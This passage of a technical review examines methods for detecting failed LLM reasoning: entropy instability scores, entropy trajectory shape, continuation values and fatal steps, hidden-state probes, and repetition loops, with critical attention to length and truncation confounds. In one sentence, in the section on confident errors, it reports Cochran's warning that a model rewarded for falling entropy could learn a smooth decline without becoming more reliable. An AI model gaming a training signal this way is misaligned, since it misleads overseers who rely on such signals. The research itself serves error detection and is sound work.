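A peak-valley spike is a token whose entropy exceeds the lowest earlier value by more than a threshold τ(r):

H(t) − min H(s) > τ(r), where s runs over all earlier tokens.

If S is the average of the two counts, the Entropy Dynamics Instability Score is

EDIS = S · (1 + Var(H)),

where Var(H) is the variance of the entropy over the answer. Take the entropies 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 1.5 and 0.2, with a window of 2 and thresholds of 1 for bursts and 0.7 for peak-valley spikes. There is one burst, from 0.1 to 1.5, and there are two peak-valley spikes, at 0.9 and 1.5. S is therefore 1.5, the variance is 0.29, and the score is 1.94.

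On 26,356 mathematics solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy. Zhu and colleagues also used EDIS to select solutions, generating 128 per problem and keeping the eight with the lowest scores. The table gives the average accuracy of the solutions, in percent, over four benchmarks.

| Model | Eight solutions without selection | Eight selected from 128 |
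|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.9 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 58.8 | 62.2 |

It is less clear that the shape of the entropy curve produces these gains. The lowest earlier value can never go up, so once the entropy has been close to zero, every later token above the threshold counts as a peak-valley spike. This count is therefore nearly the number of uncertain tokens. Both counts also grow with the length of the solution, while mean entropy does not. Wrong solutions are often longer, so EDIS may partly measure length, and the main comparison does not include length as a baseline. The thresholds also need recalibration for each model.

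The benefit may also be limited to weaker models. For the smallest model Zhu and colleagues tested, weighting each solution's vote by EDIS gave up to 60.6 percent accuracy, against 46.2 percent for a plain majority vote. Althoubi tested seven other ways of weighting votes by confidence on five benchmarks and eight models, most of them much larger. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain majority vote.

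### A steady fall in answer entropy

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) tracks answer entropy instead. Qwen2.5 7B wrote one solution to each of 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. After each step, Zhao had the model continue from that point five times and computed the entropy of the final answers. A solution counts as steady if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

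Two made-up series show why this differs from measuring the total fall.

| | Steady series | Interrupted series |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy after each step | 1.2, 0.8, 0.3 | 1.2, 1.5, 0.3 |
| Total fall | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Final entropy | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Number of rises | 0 | 1 |

The total fall in entropy was almost unrelated to correctness, with a rank correlation of −0.06. The steady solutions were correct 68.8 percent of the time and the others 46.8 percent. The model solved 63.0 percent of all 300 problems, so accepting only steady solutions raised accuracy by 5.8 points but meant rejecting 79 solutions. Used as an alarm, a rise in entropy flagged 42 of the 111 wrong solutions and 37 of the 189 correct ones, a false positive rate of about 20 percent.

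The 21.9-point gap in accuracy between steady and other solutions was unusually large. With three other random seeds, it was 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points. It was 11.5 points on the full GSM8K test set and 33.3 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 also fell as the number of rises in entropy increased, from 63.7 percent with no rises to 43.4 percent with one, 24.2 percent with two and 9.7 percent with three or more.

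Simpler methods did about as well in the 300-problem experiment. Zhao sampled three complete solutions per problem, ranked the problems by how well the three agreed, and kept the same share of them. Accuracy was 70.6 percent, and the method used about 830 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,500 for the entropy method. Ranking solutions by length, shortest first, did as well as the steady-fall rule when averaged over all possible cutoffs, but was 3.2 points less accurate at Zhao's own cutoff.

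### The preregistered reproduction

In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) repeated the study with four models on both complete test sets, after registering the hypotheses and analysis plan. Steady solutions were more accurate in all eight settings, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500, close to Zhao's full-scale results.

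The finding about the total fall in entropy held only in some settings. The fall's correlation with correctness was again near zero for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K (−0.02), but it was 0.41 on MATH-500. Cochran also compared these measures with the entropy at the last step alone, and the table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model and benchmark | Steady or not | Number of rises | Total fall | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
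| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.486 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.738 | 0.771 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.517 | 0.612 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH-500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.668 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.589 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.730 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.779 | 0.812 |
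| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.758 | 0.786 |

Final entropy predicted correctness better than the steady-or-not rule in all eight settings. A yes-or-no rule is at a disadvantage because it cannot rank solutions within either group, but final entropy also did better than the number of rises in seven settings. The total fall is the first entropy minus the final entropy, so it probably predicts correctness on MATH-500 mainly because final entropy does. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the final entropy.

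Part of the advantage of final entropy comes from how Cochran defined a correct answer. Cochran took the majority answer among the last five continuations as the model's answer, and computed final entropy from the same five. When Cochran rescored 100 MATH-500 problems using the answer in the original solution, the AUROC of final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the AUROC of the number of rises stayed at 0.660.

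The steady-fall rule was almost useless for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K solutions and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 solutions showed a steady fall in entropy. Its solutions have many steps, and entropy can rise at any of them.

The rule also gave less early warning than Zhao had reported. On Zhao's 300 problems, the first two changes in entropy recovered 76 percent of the accuracy gap. For the same model, Cochran recovered 50 percent on GSM8K and 22 percent on MATH-500.

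### Truncated chains

Zhao's study limited solutions to 512 tokens, and Cochran's limited them to 600. A solution that hits the limit stops before its answer, which can create a false link between entropy and correctness. Continuations from an unfinished solution still give different answers, so the final entropy is high and the total drop is small. Hard problems tend to produce both long solutions and wrong answers, so a small drop would be correlated with errors even if entropy didn't reflect the quality of the reasoning.

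A 600-token limit cut off 36 percent of Qwen2.5's solutions on MATH-500. Cochran raised the limit to 1,280 tokens, which reduced the share to 3.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between total fall in entropy and correctness moved up, from 0.34–0.49 to 0.42–0.57. The correlation should have shrunk if truncation had caused it, so truncation does not seem to explain that result.

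Truncation distorted other figures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored 34 percent on GSM8K, far below its real ability, because many of its solutions never reached an answer. "Final entropy" also measures different things in finished and truncated solutions. After a finished solution, the model often has nothing to add, so the last usable measurement comes from the step before the answer. In the 100 problems Cochran examined in detail, this happened in 65 of the 67 finished solutions and none of the 33 truncated ones. Zhao did not report how many solutions were truncated, but at Zhao's length limit, Cochran's setup truncated 45 percent of solutions on MATH-500.

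### When falling entropy means progress

Entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, so it cannot show which answer is correct. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state the condition under which it should nevertheless track correctness. Let δ be the fall in answer entropy at one step, and let

Δ = log(p(correct) after the step / p(correct) before the step).

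The assumption is that Δ is positive on average over the steps where δ is positive. This means that when the model becomes more certain, it moves towards the right answer on average. The researchers prove that a fall in entropy alone does not guarantee this, and a small example shows why.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Entropy | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.05 | |
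| After a helpful step | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | +0.81 |
| After a misleading step | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 | −2.08 |

The two steps reduce entropy by the same amount. If a model takes misleading steps often enough, a steady fall in entropy is no longer a good sign.

Testing the assumption at every step would require too much computation, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues instead measured the correlation between answer entropy and the negative log probability of the correct answer along each solution. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tends to become more probable as the model becomes more certain. The table shows this correlation for four of the models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses.

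| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | Competition algebra, base | Competition algebra, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Tuning raised the correlation in every row, though Qwen2.5's was already high without it. In a more direct test, the researchers trained the base version of Gemma 2 2B on worked GSM8K solutions, and its correlation on new GSM8K problems went from negative to positive.

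They attribute the weaker results on algebra to problems that are too hard for a model. That fits the small Llama model, but truncation may explain the most extreme case, a DeepSeek-R1-distilled model that scored 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on algebra, with solutions limited to 600 tokens. Cochran found that this limit cut off 58 percent of the solutions by what appears to be the same model in a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems.

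### Confident errors

None of the entropy measures described here can detect a wrong answer that the model gives with confidence. If all five continuations give the same wrong answer from the first step on, answer entropy is 0 throughout. Zhao's rule allows entropy to stay level, so it counts that solution as steady. Entropy can also fall because the model has started repeating itself.

Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 without reasoning to 0.51 with it. It rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Nine of these had enough data to restrict the comparison to problems that both modes got wrong at least once, and it rose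 in all nine under that restriction too. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, but a larger share of the remaining errors are hard to detect from disagreement between answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer's tokens predicted a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

Next-token entropy may still help if the model hesitated before it committed to an answer. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, trained classifiers on the average and peak uncertainty in the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of a solution. For some combinations of model and benchmark, these opening tokens predicted failure better than the whole solution, which the researchers interpret as early commitment to a wrong path. For others, the whole solution worked best. The level of uncertainty predicted failure better than the shape of its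 curve alone. But the researchers chose the best of six lengths on the same data they used to test it, so some of the apparent commitment points may be due to chance.

Training can weaken these signals further. In *ERR+* (2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues reward a model for large drops in next-token entropy, after finding that correct solutions contain more and larger drops. They give the reward only when the final answer is correct, so that the model can't earn it by being decisively wrong. This training still encourages falling entropy, and Cochran warns that a model could learn to produce a smooth decline without becoming more reliable.

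Semantic entropy probes have the same limitation, even though they use hidden states. They are trained to predict how much the model's sampled answers vary in meaning, so even a perfect probe would give a low score to an error that the model repeats consistently. A probe trained on correctness does not have this limitation. The most useful test of hidden states would therefore be on wrong answers that the model gives every time, because sampling more answers cannot reveal those errors.

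## Finding the step at which a reasoning trace fails

A probe trained on correctness can flag a confident error that entropy misses, but choosing a remedy requires knowing the type of failure, which a single score for the whole trace doesn't identify. If the model came close to a solution, a second attempt takes little compute and may succeed. If a bad step ruined a promising start, the system could rewind to the point before it, but only if it knows which step was bad. If the problem is beyond the model, retrying and rewinding both waste compute, and a stronger model or a person has to take over.

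### Continuation value

The continuation value of a partial trace is the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from that point:

V(t) = P(correct final answer | problem and steps 1 to t).

Researchers estimate it as the share of rollouts (fresh continuations from that point) that end correctly. The table shows a made-up trace with eight rollouts after each step.

| Step | What happens | Correct rollouts | Estimated V | Highest V from here on |
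|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only the problem is given | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 1 | correct equation | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | sign error | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | sign corrected | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | correct simplification | 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 5 | valid solution discarded | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | check of the remaining solution | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | wrong answer | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

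The last column is V*(t), the maximum of V(s) over all steps s ≥ t. Subhnil and colleagues define the fatal step as the first step at which V*(t) is at most 0.1. The fatal step here is step 5, because the trace recovered from the error at step 2. In a capability gap, V* is already at most 0.1 at step 0, and in a near miss it never falls that low.

This definition uses information from later in the trace, which a live monitor does not have. After step 2, such a monitor could not determine that the model would correct the sign. It can estimate the chance of recovery, but in general it cannot identify the fatal step with certainty.

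Estimates from a small number of rollouts are also noisy. If the true chance of success after step 2 were 0.2, eight independent rollouts would all fail 17 percent of the time. Whether a single success meets the threshold depends on the number of rollouts. One success in 8 gives 0.125 and counts as recoverable, while one in 16 gives 0.0625 and does not.

### Failure types and what the probe misses

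Subhnil and colleagues collected 144,000 solutions to 35,854 hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models (4B and 8B). They split each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran 8 or 16 rollouts from about 60 percent of the steps in each wrong solution.

Their main probe is a small transformer that takes as input the hidden states of layers 23 and 24 at successive steps. It is trained only on whether the final answer was correct. In detection, its AUROC is 0.81 at both model sizes, compared with 0.78 at 4B and 0.77 at 8B for text features. The difference is statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states. After they removed the influence of length, difficulty and three other properties of the problem and answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.73 at 4B and 0.72 at 8B.

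The table shows how often each failure type occurred and how often the probe missed it. A miss means the probe gave a wrong trace at least a 50 percent chance of being correct. The shares come from the reported counts.

| Failure type | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Fatal step | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
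| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff of one half. Only 20 percent of the smaller model's traces and 17 percent of the larger one's were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe estimates a chance of success below one half only when there is strong evidence of failure. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but cause more false alarms.

The difference between failure types does not depend on the cutoff. When a random fatal-step trace was paired with a random near miss at 8B, the probe gave the fatal-step trace the higher chance of being correct 76 percent of the time. One plausible reason is that the right answer is still reachable at the end of a near miss, so the final states may show more uncertainty. After a fatal step, almost every continuation is wrong, and the model may assign a high probability to a wrong answer. With length, difficulty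 and two other variables held fixed, the miss rate was still 12.5 percentage points higher for fatal-step traces than for near misses at 8B, but only 3.7 points higher at 4B.

Subhnil and colleagues found the reverse order with a probe trained on rollout success rates for wrong traces. At 8B, it ranked fatal-step traces above near misses only 40 percent of the time. The two probes differed in more than their training labels, for example in whether they could read later steps, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal. A low confidence score therefore doesn't by itself indicate which remedy to choose.

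Capability gaps were hard to distinguish from fatal-step failures. The best classifier used transcoder activations, which come from a sparse approximation of the model's feed-forward layers. It reached an AUROC of 0.67 on the 4B model and 0.72 on the 8B model, about 0.05 above the best baseline without hidden states. The same classifier on ordinary hidden states scored 0.58 and 0.65, below that baseline for both models.

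### A rule that uses only length

Fatal steps tend to come late, at a median of 70 percent of the way through the trace at 4B and 75 percent at 8B. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that looks only at the number of steps L:

predicted step = round(f · (L − 1)).

The fraction f comes from separate training traces. With f = 0.75, the rule predicts step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the fatal step. Since each step has at least 400 tokens, this is a generous window of roughly 2,000 tokens or more.

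The main competitor, called the pointer probe, takes the whole finished trace as input and learns directly from labeled fatal steps. The value probe instead learns to predict rollout success rates.

| Test | Probe hits | Length-rule hits | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B, 2,289 traces | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Pointer probe, 4B, second set of 818 traces | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
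| Value probe, 8B, hidden states only | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The one exception was an ensemble that averaged the five pointer probes trained with extra weight on rare failure types. It beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 5.0. A second ensemble, without the extra weight, had a 1.7-point advantage that was not clearly different from zero. The pointer probes may therefore pick up some information beyond length, but too little to be very useful so far.

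Step position can also create a false signal. At 8B, the main probe's estimate of success was 3.5 percentage points lower at the fatal step than elsewhere in the trace, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. At 4B, the same comparison reduced the difference from 2.1 points to 0.2, which was no longer statistically clear.

Subhnil and colleagues acknowledge two problems that could hide a real signal. They recorded the hidden states up to 512 tokens too early, so in about half of the traces the reading for the last step came from an earlier step. They also ran few rollouts per step, which made the labels noisy. Two sets of rollouts gave different failure types for 84 of 815 traces, and nobody knows how well a perfect locator could score against such labels. The researchers think the noisy labels are the bigger problem. They also tested only one model family, and they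 counted a rollout as a success if it reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

### Transport geometry

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, report much better results for locating errors. They average the final-layer hidden states over each step and expect the path to make an unusual jump at the first error. The size of the jump is a transport cost, the average squared distance from the new point to the points seen in correct steps. If x combines the position, the latest movement and the change in movement, the cost is

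S(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ A (x − μ) + constant,

where μ is the average over correct steps and A sets the weight of each direction. Despite its name, the cost is thus a weighted squared distance from an average, much like the Mahalanobis distance that Min and colleagues use to detect attacks.

The method uses a "teacher" that finds the 16 directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps, then computes features of the hidden-state path in those directions. A "student" learns to imitate the teacher from the raw hidden states. Only the student could be used in practice, because the teacher needs labels showing which steps of the trace are correct, even at test time.

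The table shows how often each method found the first error, in percent. ProcessBench and PRM800K contain mathematics solutions with labeled steps.

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (needs the labels) | 68.7 | 88.4 | 68.7 | 93.2 |
| Student | 34.4 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 96.8 |
| Token entropy | 46.3 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 68.5 |
| Perplexity | 43.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 78.2 |
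| Attention scores | 43.8 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Linear probe | 24.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 89.3 |

Alvarez and Baheri treat the teacher as evidence that the hidden states contain a geometric signal, but the way it uses the labels undermines that evidence. The teacher centers each trace on the average of its correct steps, and points tend to lie closer to an average that includes them. Suppose the states were pure noise with variance σ² and a trace had five correct steps. In any one direction, the expected squared distance from their average would be 0.8σ² for those five steps and 1.2σ² for an incorrect one. The teacher could therefore find a difference between correct and incorrect steps even if errors had no effect on the hidden states.

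The student doesn't have this advantage. It did well on three datasets, but on ProcessBench it located fewer first errors than three of the four baselines, including entropy. Its AUROC for classifying individual steps on ProcessBench was still 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe and 0.57 for entropy.

Step position may explain part of that AUROC. Alvarez and Baheri label every step after the first error as wrong, even if the step itself is sound. Within any trace that contains an error, a score equal to the step number would therefore rank every wrong step above every correct one. The student reads the whole trace in both directions, so it can learn each step's position. Alvarez and Baheri did not compare the student with a baseline based on position or length.

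Subhnil and colleagues measured how far each step's hidden state was from states in correct solutions to the same problem. This distance identified the fatal step with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.56, whereas the step's relative position alone reached 0.63 to 0.74.

The student also transferred poorly to new datasets and models. When Alvarez and Baheri trained it on all the other datasets and tested it on PRM800K, its AUROC was 0.51, and it found the first error in 9.7 percent of cases. Its AUROC across models ranged from 0.33 to 0.59, which is less surprising because different models encode information in different coordinates.

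### Probe trajectories

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, also follow a signal through the trace, but they predict the trace's final outcome rather than the failing step. Their trajectory is a probe's output after each token. To make the output fluctuate less, the probe uses the highest value that each of its internal features has reached so far, so the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 become 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The output can still fall, because some features have negative weights.

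A second classifier then uses 55 summary features of this curve, including its volatility, trend and final level. The baseline, or static probe, uses only the curve's last value. The researchers tested how well both methods predict harmful responses and wrong mathematics answers from seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

For harmful responses, the comparison of the two methods covered 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. The curve helped most where the static probe was weak.

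| AUROC of the static probe | Combinations | Average gain from the curve, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | 21.7 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 6.8 |
| 0.80 or higher | 49 | 0.0 |

Some of the gain may come from better labels. The static probe was trained on existing examples placed in a template, while the second classifier was trained on the model's own behavior. On the WildGuardMix test set, using the curve raised the average AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96, but a static probe trained on the model's own behavior also averaged 0.96.

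In mathematics, the most useful features measured volatility, such as how often the curve crossed its average. When the researchers trained on six categories of competition problems and tested on the seventh, using the curve improved AUROC by an average of 6.3 points. Only 8 of the 49 gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and 7 of those came from one model.

In transfer between mathematics datasets, the curve gave no improvement for the five Qwen and Llama models, but it added 24.3 and 56.6 points for the two Gemma models on GSM8K, where their static probes were weakest. The lowest static AUROC on GSM8K was 0.31, which is worse than chance but still informative, since reversing the score would give 0.69. An earlier draft reported better transfer, but the researchers had trained the second classifier on the test data and picked the best of three classifiers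 each time.

They removed the number of tokens from the features and concluded that length did not explain their mathematics results. But other features still depend on length. The same rise in the curve gives a slope ten times smaller if it takes ten times as many tokens, and a longer trace can contain more peaks. A classifier could recover length from such features, and they did not test length alone.

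The signal also appears too early to mark a fatal step. In mathematics, the first 5 percent of the trace gave nearly the full AUROC. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a simple probe on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The hidden state after the first step predicted a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the full trace and 0.59 for a classifier that read the first step's text. The sample had only 89 traces, and the confidence interval for the first-step figure runs from 0.63 to 0.84. Such an early score may reflect how hard the problem is for the model or a poor choice of approach. It can help decide whether to continue a trace, but not where to rewind it.

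### Different definitions of the failing step

The results of Alvarez and Baheri and of Subhnil and colleagues seem to conflict partly because they concern different steps. In the example trace, the first incorrect step is step 2, which contains the sign error, and the fatal step is step 5. Alvarez and Baheri would label steps 2 to 7 as wrong, including the correction at step 3. The fatal step is defined using rollouts, but an older rule that also uses rollouts picks the first step with the lowest success rate, which is step 2 here. The older rule agreed with the fatal step in only 15 percent of fatal-step traces at 4B and 12.5 percent at 8B.

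Rollouts measure a step's correctness only indirectly. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that they can label a wrong step as correct if the model later fixes the error, or a correct step as wrong if the model cannot finish the problem. The labels also depend heavily on which model writes the continuations, according to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026).

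The choice of label can reverse which detector looks better. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained to score reasoning steps. Those trained on human labels did better on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first incorrect step, while those trained on rollouts did better at choosing the best of eight solutions. For agents, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines the failing step differently, as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that even its strongest text-based judge classified 81.6 percent of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8 percent of runs.

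Differences in definition do not explain all of the results. The student's weak result on ProcessBench suggests that errors are hard to locate under either definition, and its better results still need a comparison with step position. A fair test would label the same traces under both definitions and include the length rule each time.

The best definition also depends on the purpose. A reader checking whether an argument is valid needs the first incorrect step, while a system deciding where to rewind needs continuation values. Even with those values, the fatal step may be a poor guide to where to rewind. Subhnil and colleagues found that the highest remaining chance of success was usually already low just before the fatal step. In many traces, that step may therefore be the end of a gradual decline, and restarting just before it would rarely help. It would be better to restart just before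 a large drop in continuation value.

Rollouts can find such drops, but they take a lot of compute. In a replay on stored data, a search located the fatal step to within two steps in 80.4 percent of traces, after checking an average of 6.6 points per trace. At 4 to 8 rollouts per point, this requires roughly 26 to 53 continuations per wrong solution. The 80.4 percent is optimistic because the search used the same rollouts that had defined the fatal step.

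## Detecting repetition loops

A repetition loop is much easier to find than a fatal step because it is visible in the text. Hidden states are therefore useful only if they warn earlier or reveal repetition that a text comparison would miss.

### How a loop starts

Pipis and colleagues measured how often open reasoning models loop on competition mathematics, generating 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token. All the models looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. Of the Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its larger model R1, the one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of its responses at low temperature, and the one with 32 billion looped in 37 percent.

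Training also affects how often a model loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose answers it had learned from, looped in 4 percent. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. They describe two ways such errors cause loops.

Repetition loops can arise when the useful next step is hard to learn. Suppose the teacher takes that step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. The student easily learns to restate facts, but it cannot tell which of n possible steps is the useful one, so it gives each a probability of 0.7/n. With two possible steps, each gets 0.35, which is still more than the 0.3 for restating. With three, each gets only 0.23, so greedy decoding restates the fact, then faces the same choice and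 restates it again.

In the other case, the student's probabilities are nearly right. If five options are equally good, small errors put one of them slightly ahead, and the same option tends to stay ahead when the choice comes up again. Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer to search a graph with five branches. Its preferred branch was the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the junction. It found the goal 44 percent of the time with greedy decoding, compared with about 99 percent with some randomness added.

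A higher temperature reduces repetition without correcting the probabilities. When the useful step was hard to learn, the small transformer's searches at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports something similar for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-trained model. In 52 percent of its failed competition solutions, the model kept restarting from a point it had already rejected. Random sampling lowered that share only to 38 percent.

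### How a loop sustains itself

Once text has repeated a few times, it makes further repetition more likely. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models direct most of their attention to the first few tokens of the context and the most recent 128 or so. As repeated sentences fill those recent tokens, they draw more attention, which raises the probability of the same sentence coming next.

Pipis and colleagues observed the effect in the next-token probabilities, which look normal at the start of a loop and become more concentrated with each repetition. Very few looping examples in the training data are enough to cause this. When one in a thousand training examples for the small transformer was an endless loop, its probability of going back to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. Even a modest rise matters, because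 increasing the chance of each further repetition from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the chance of ten more repetitions from 11 to 90 percent.

An experiment that changed attention directly gives some evidence that attention contributes to loops. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, shifted attention back towards its usual distribution while five models answered prompts that tend to cause loops. The average loop rate fell from 37.0 to 27.2 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall on average. Most of the loops remained, so attention is probably not the whole cause.

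Models can also leave loops under random sampling, although loops have been described as inescapable. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of paragraphs after the start of a loop that were nearly identical to an earlier one. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-trained Qwen model on MATH-500, the share was 90 percent with greedy decoding but 22 percent at a temperature of 0.6. At that temperature, the model must often have gone on to write something new.

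### LoopBench

Models loop too rarely on ordinary benchmarks for a detailed study, so Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, split evenly across seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, often to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes.

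The benchmark distinguishes two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, the model repeats a string of digits, and the repeated stretch is longer than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, it repeats one or more sentences. The table shows the percentage of responses with each kind of loop at three temperatures. Duan and colleagues also let the models choose from more candidate tokens at higher temperatures.

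| Model | Numerical, 0.1 | Numerical, 0.6 | Numerical, 1.0 | Statement, 0.1 | Statement, 0.6 | Statement, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 61.4 | 44.9 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.3 | 18.9 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 19.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 | 33.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
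| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.4 | 19.0 | 14.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Statement loops mainly affect reasoning models and become rare at temperature 1. Numerical loops occur in every type of model and are more persistent. In Phi-4-reasoning, they became more common as the temperature rose. All these runs used a mild penalty on repeated tokens, which did not prevent loops. Closed models from 2025 looped less. At default settings with reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5 percent of the problems, almost always repeating digits.

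Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The relation depends on the model family. In the DeepSeek-trained Qwen family, the total loop rate at temperature 0.6 falls from 62 percent at 7 billion parameters to 50 percent at 32 billion, but in the Qwen3 family it stays between 27 and 31 percent.

Some of the printed problems make these rates hard to interpret. One is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer contains 700 zeros in a row, which the 500-token rule could count as a loop. Another, a path-planning problem, has no solution, because each move changes the sum of the coordinates by one and the path must go from a sum of 0 to 36 without visiting any point where the sum is 3. A model that keeps trying new routes on that problem is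 failing to recognize an impossible task, which is a different fault from getting stuck on a solvable one.

### Signs before the text repeats

A statement loop begins abruptly, as entropy collapses and the top token's score jumps. Duan and colleagues found that the hidden states of repeated tokens and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers then converge at nearly every depth of the network.

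These changes occur during the repetition, so they give no advance warning. Circling through clusters of similar sentences may be an early sign, since it begins before the wording repeats. Most sentences in those clusters express doubt. One cluster contains "Wait, let me think differently", "Wait, maybe I misread the problem" and other attempts to start again. Another contains remarks that the problem seems complex and that an idea is not helpful. The clusters seem to group sentences by tone as much as by content, so a return to the same cluster may show that the model is hesitating again, but it does not show that the model is repeating an argument.

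Hesitation is also visible in the text. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping solutions with 50 others and found that words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" were most frequent just before a loop began. The model also paid unusual attention to earlier occurrences of these words. Counting them over the last few hundred tokens might therefore give much of the same warning as the hidden states, but Duan and colleagues did not test such a count as an alarm.

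### The CUSUM alarm

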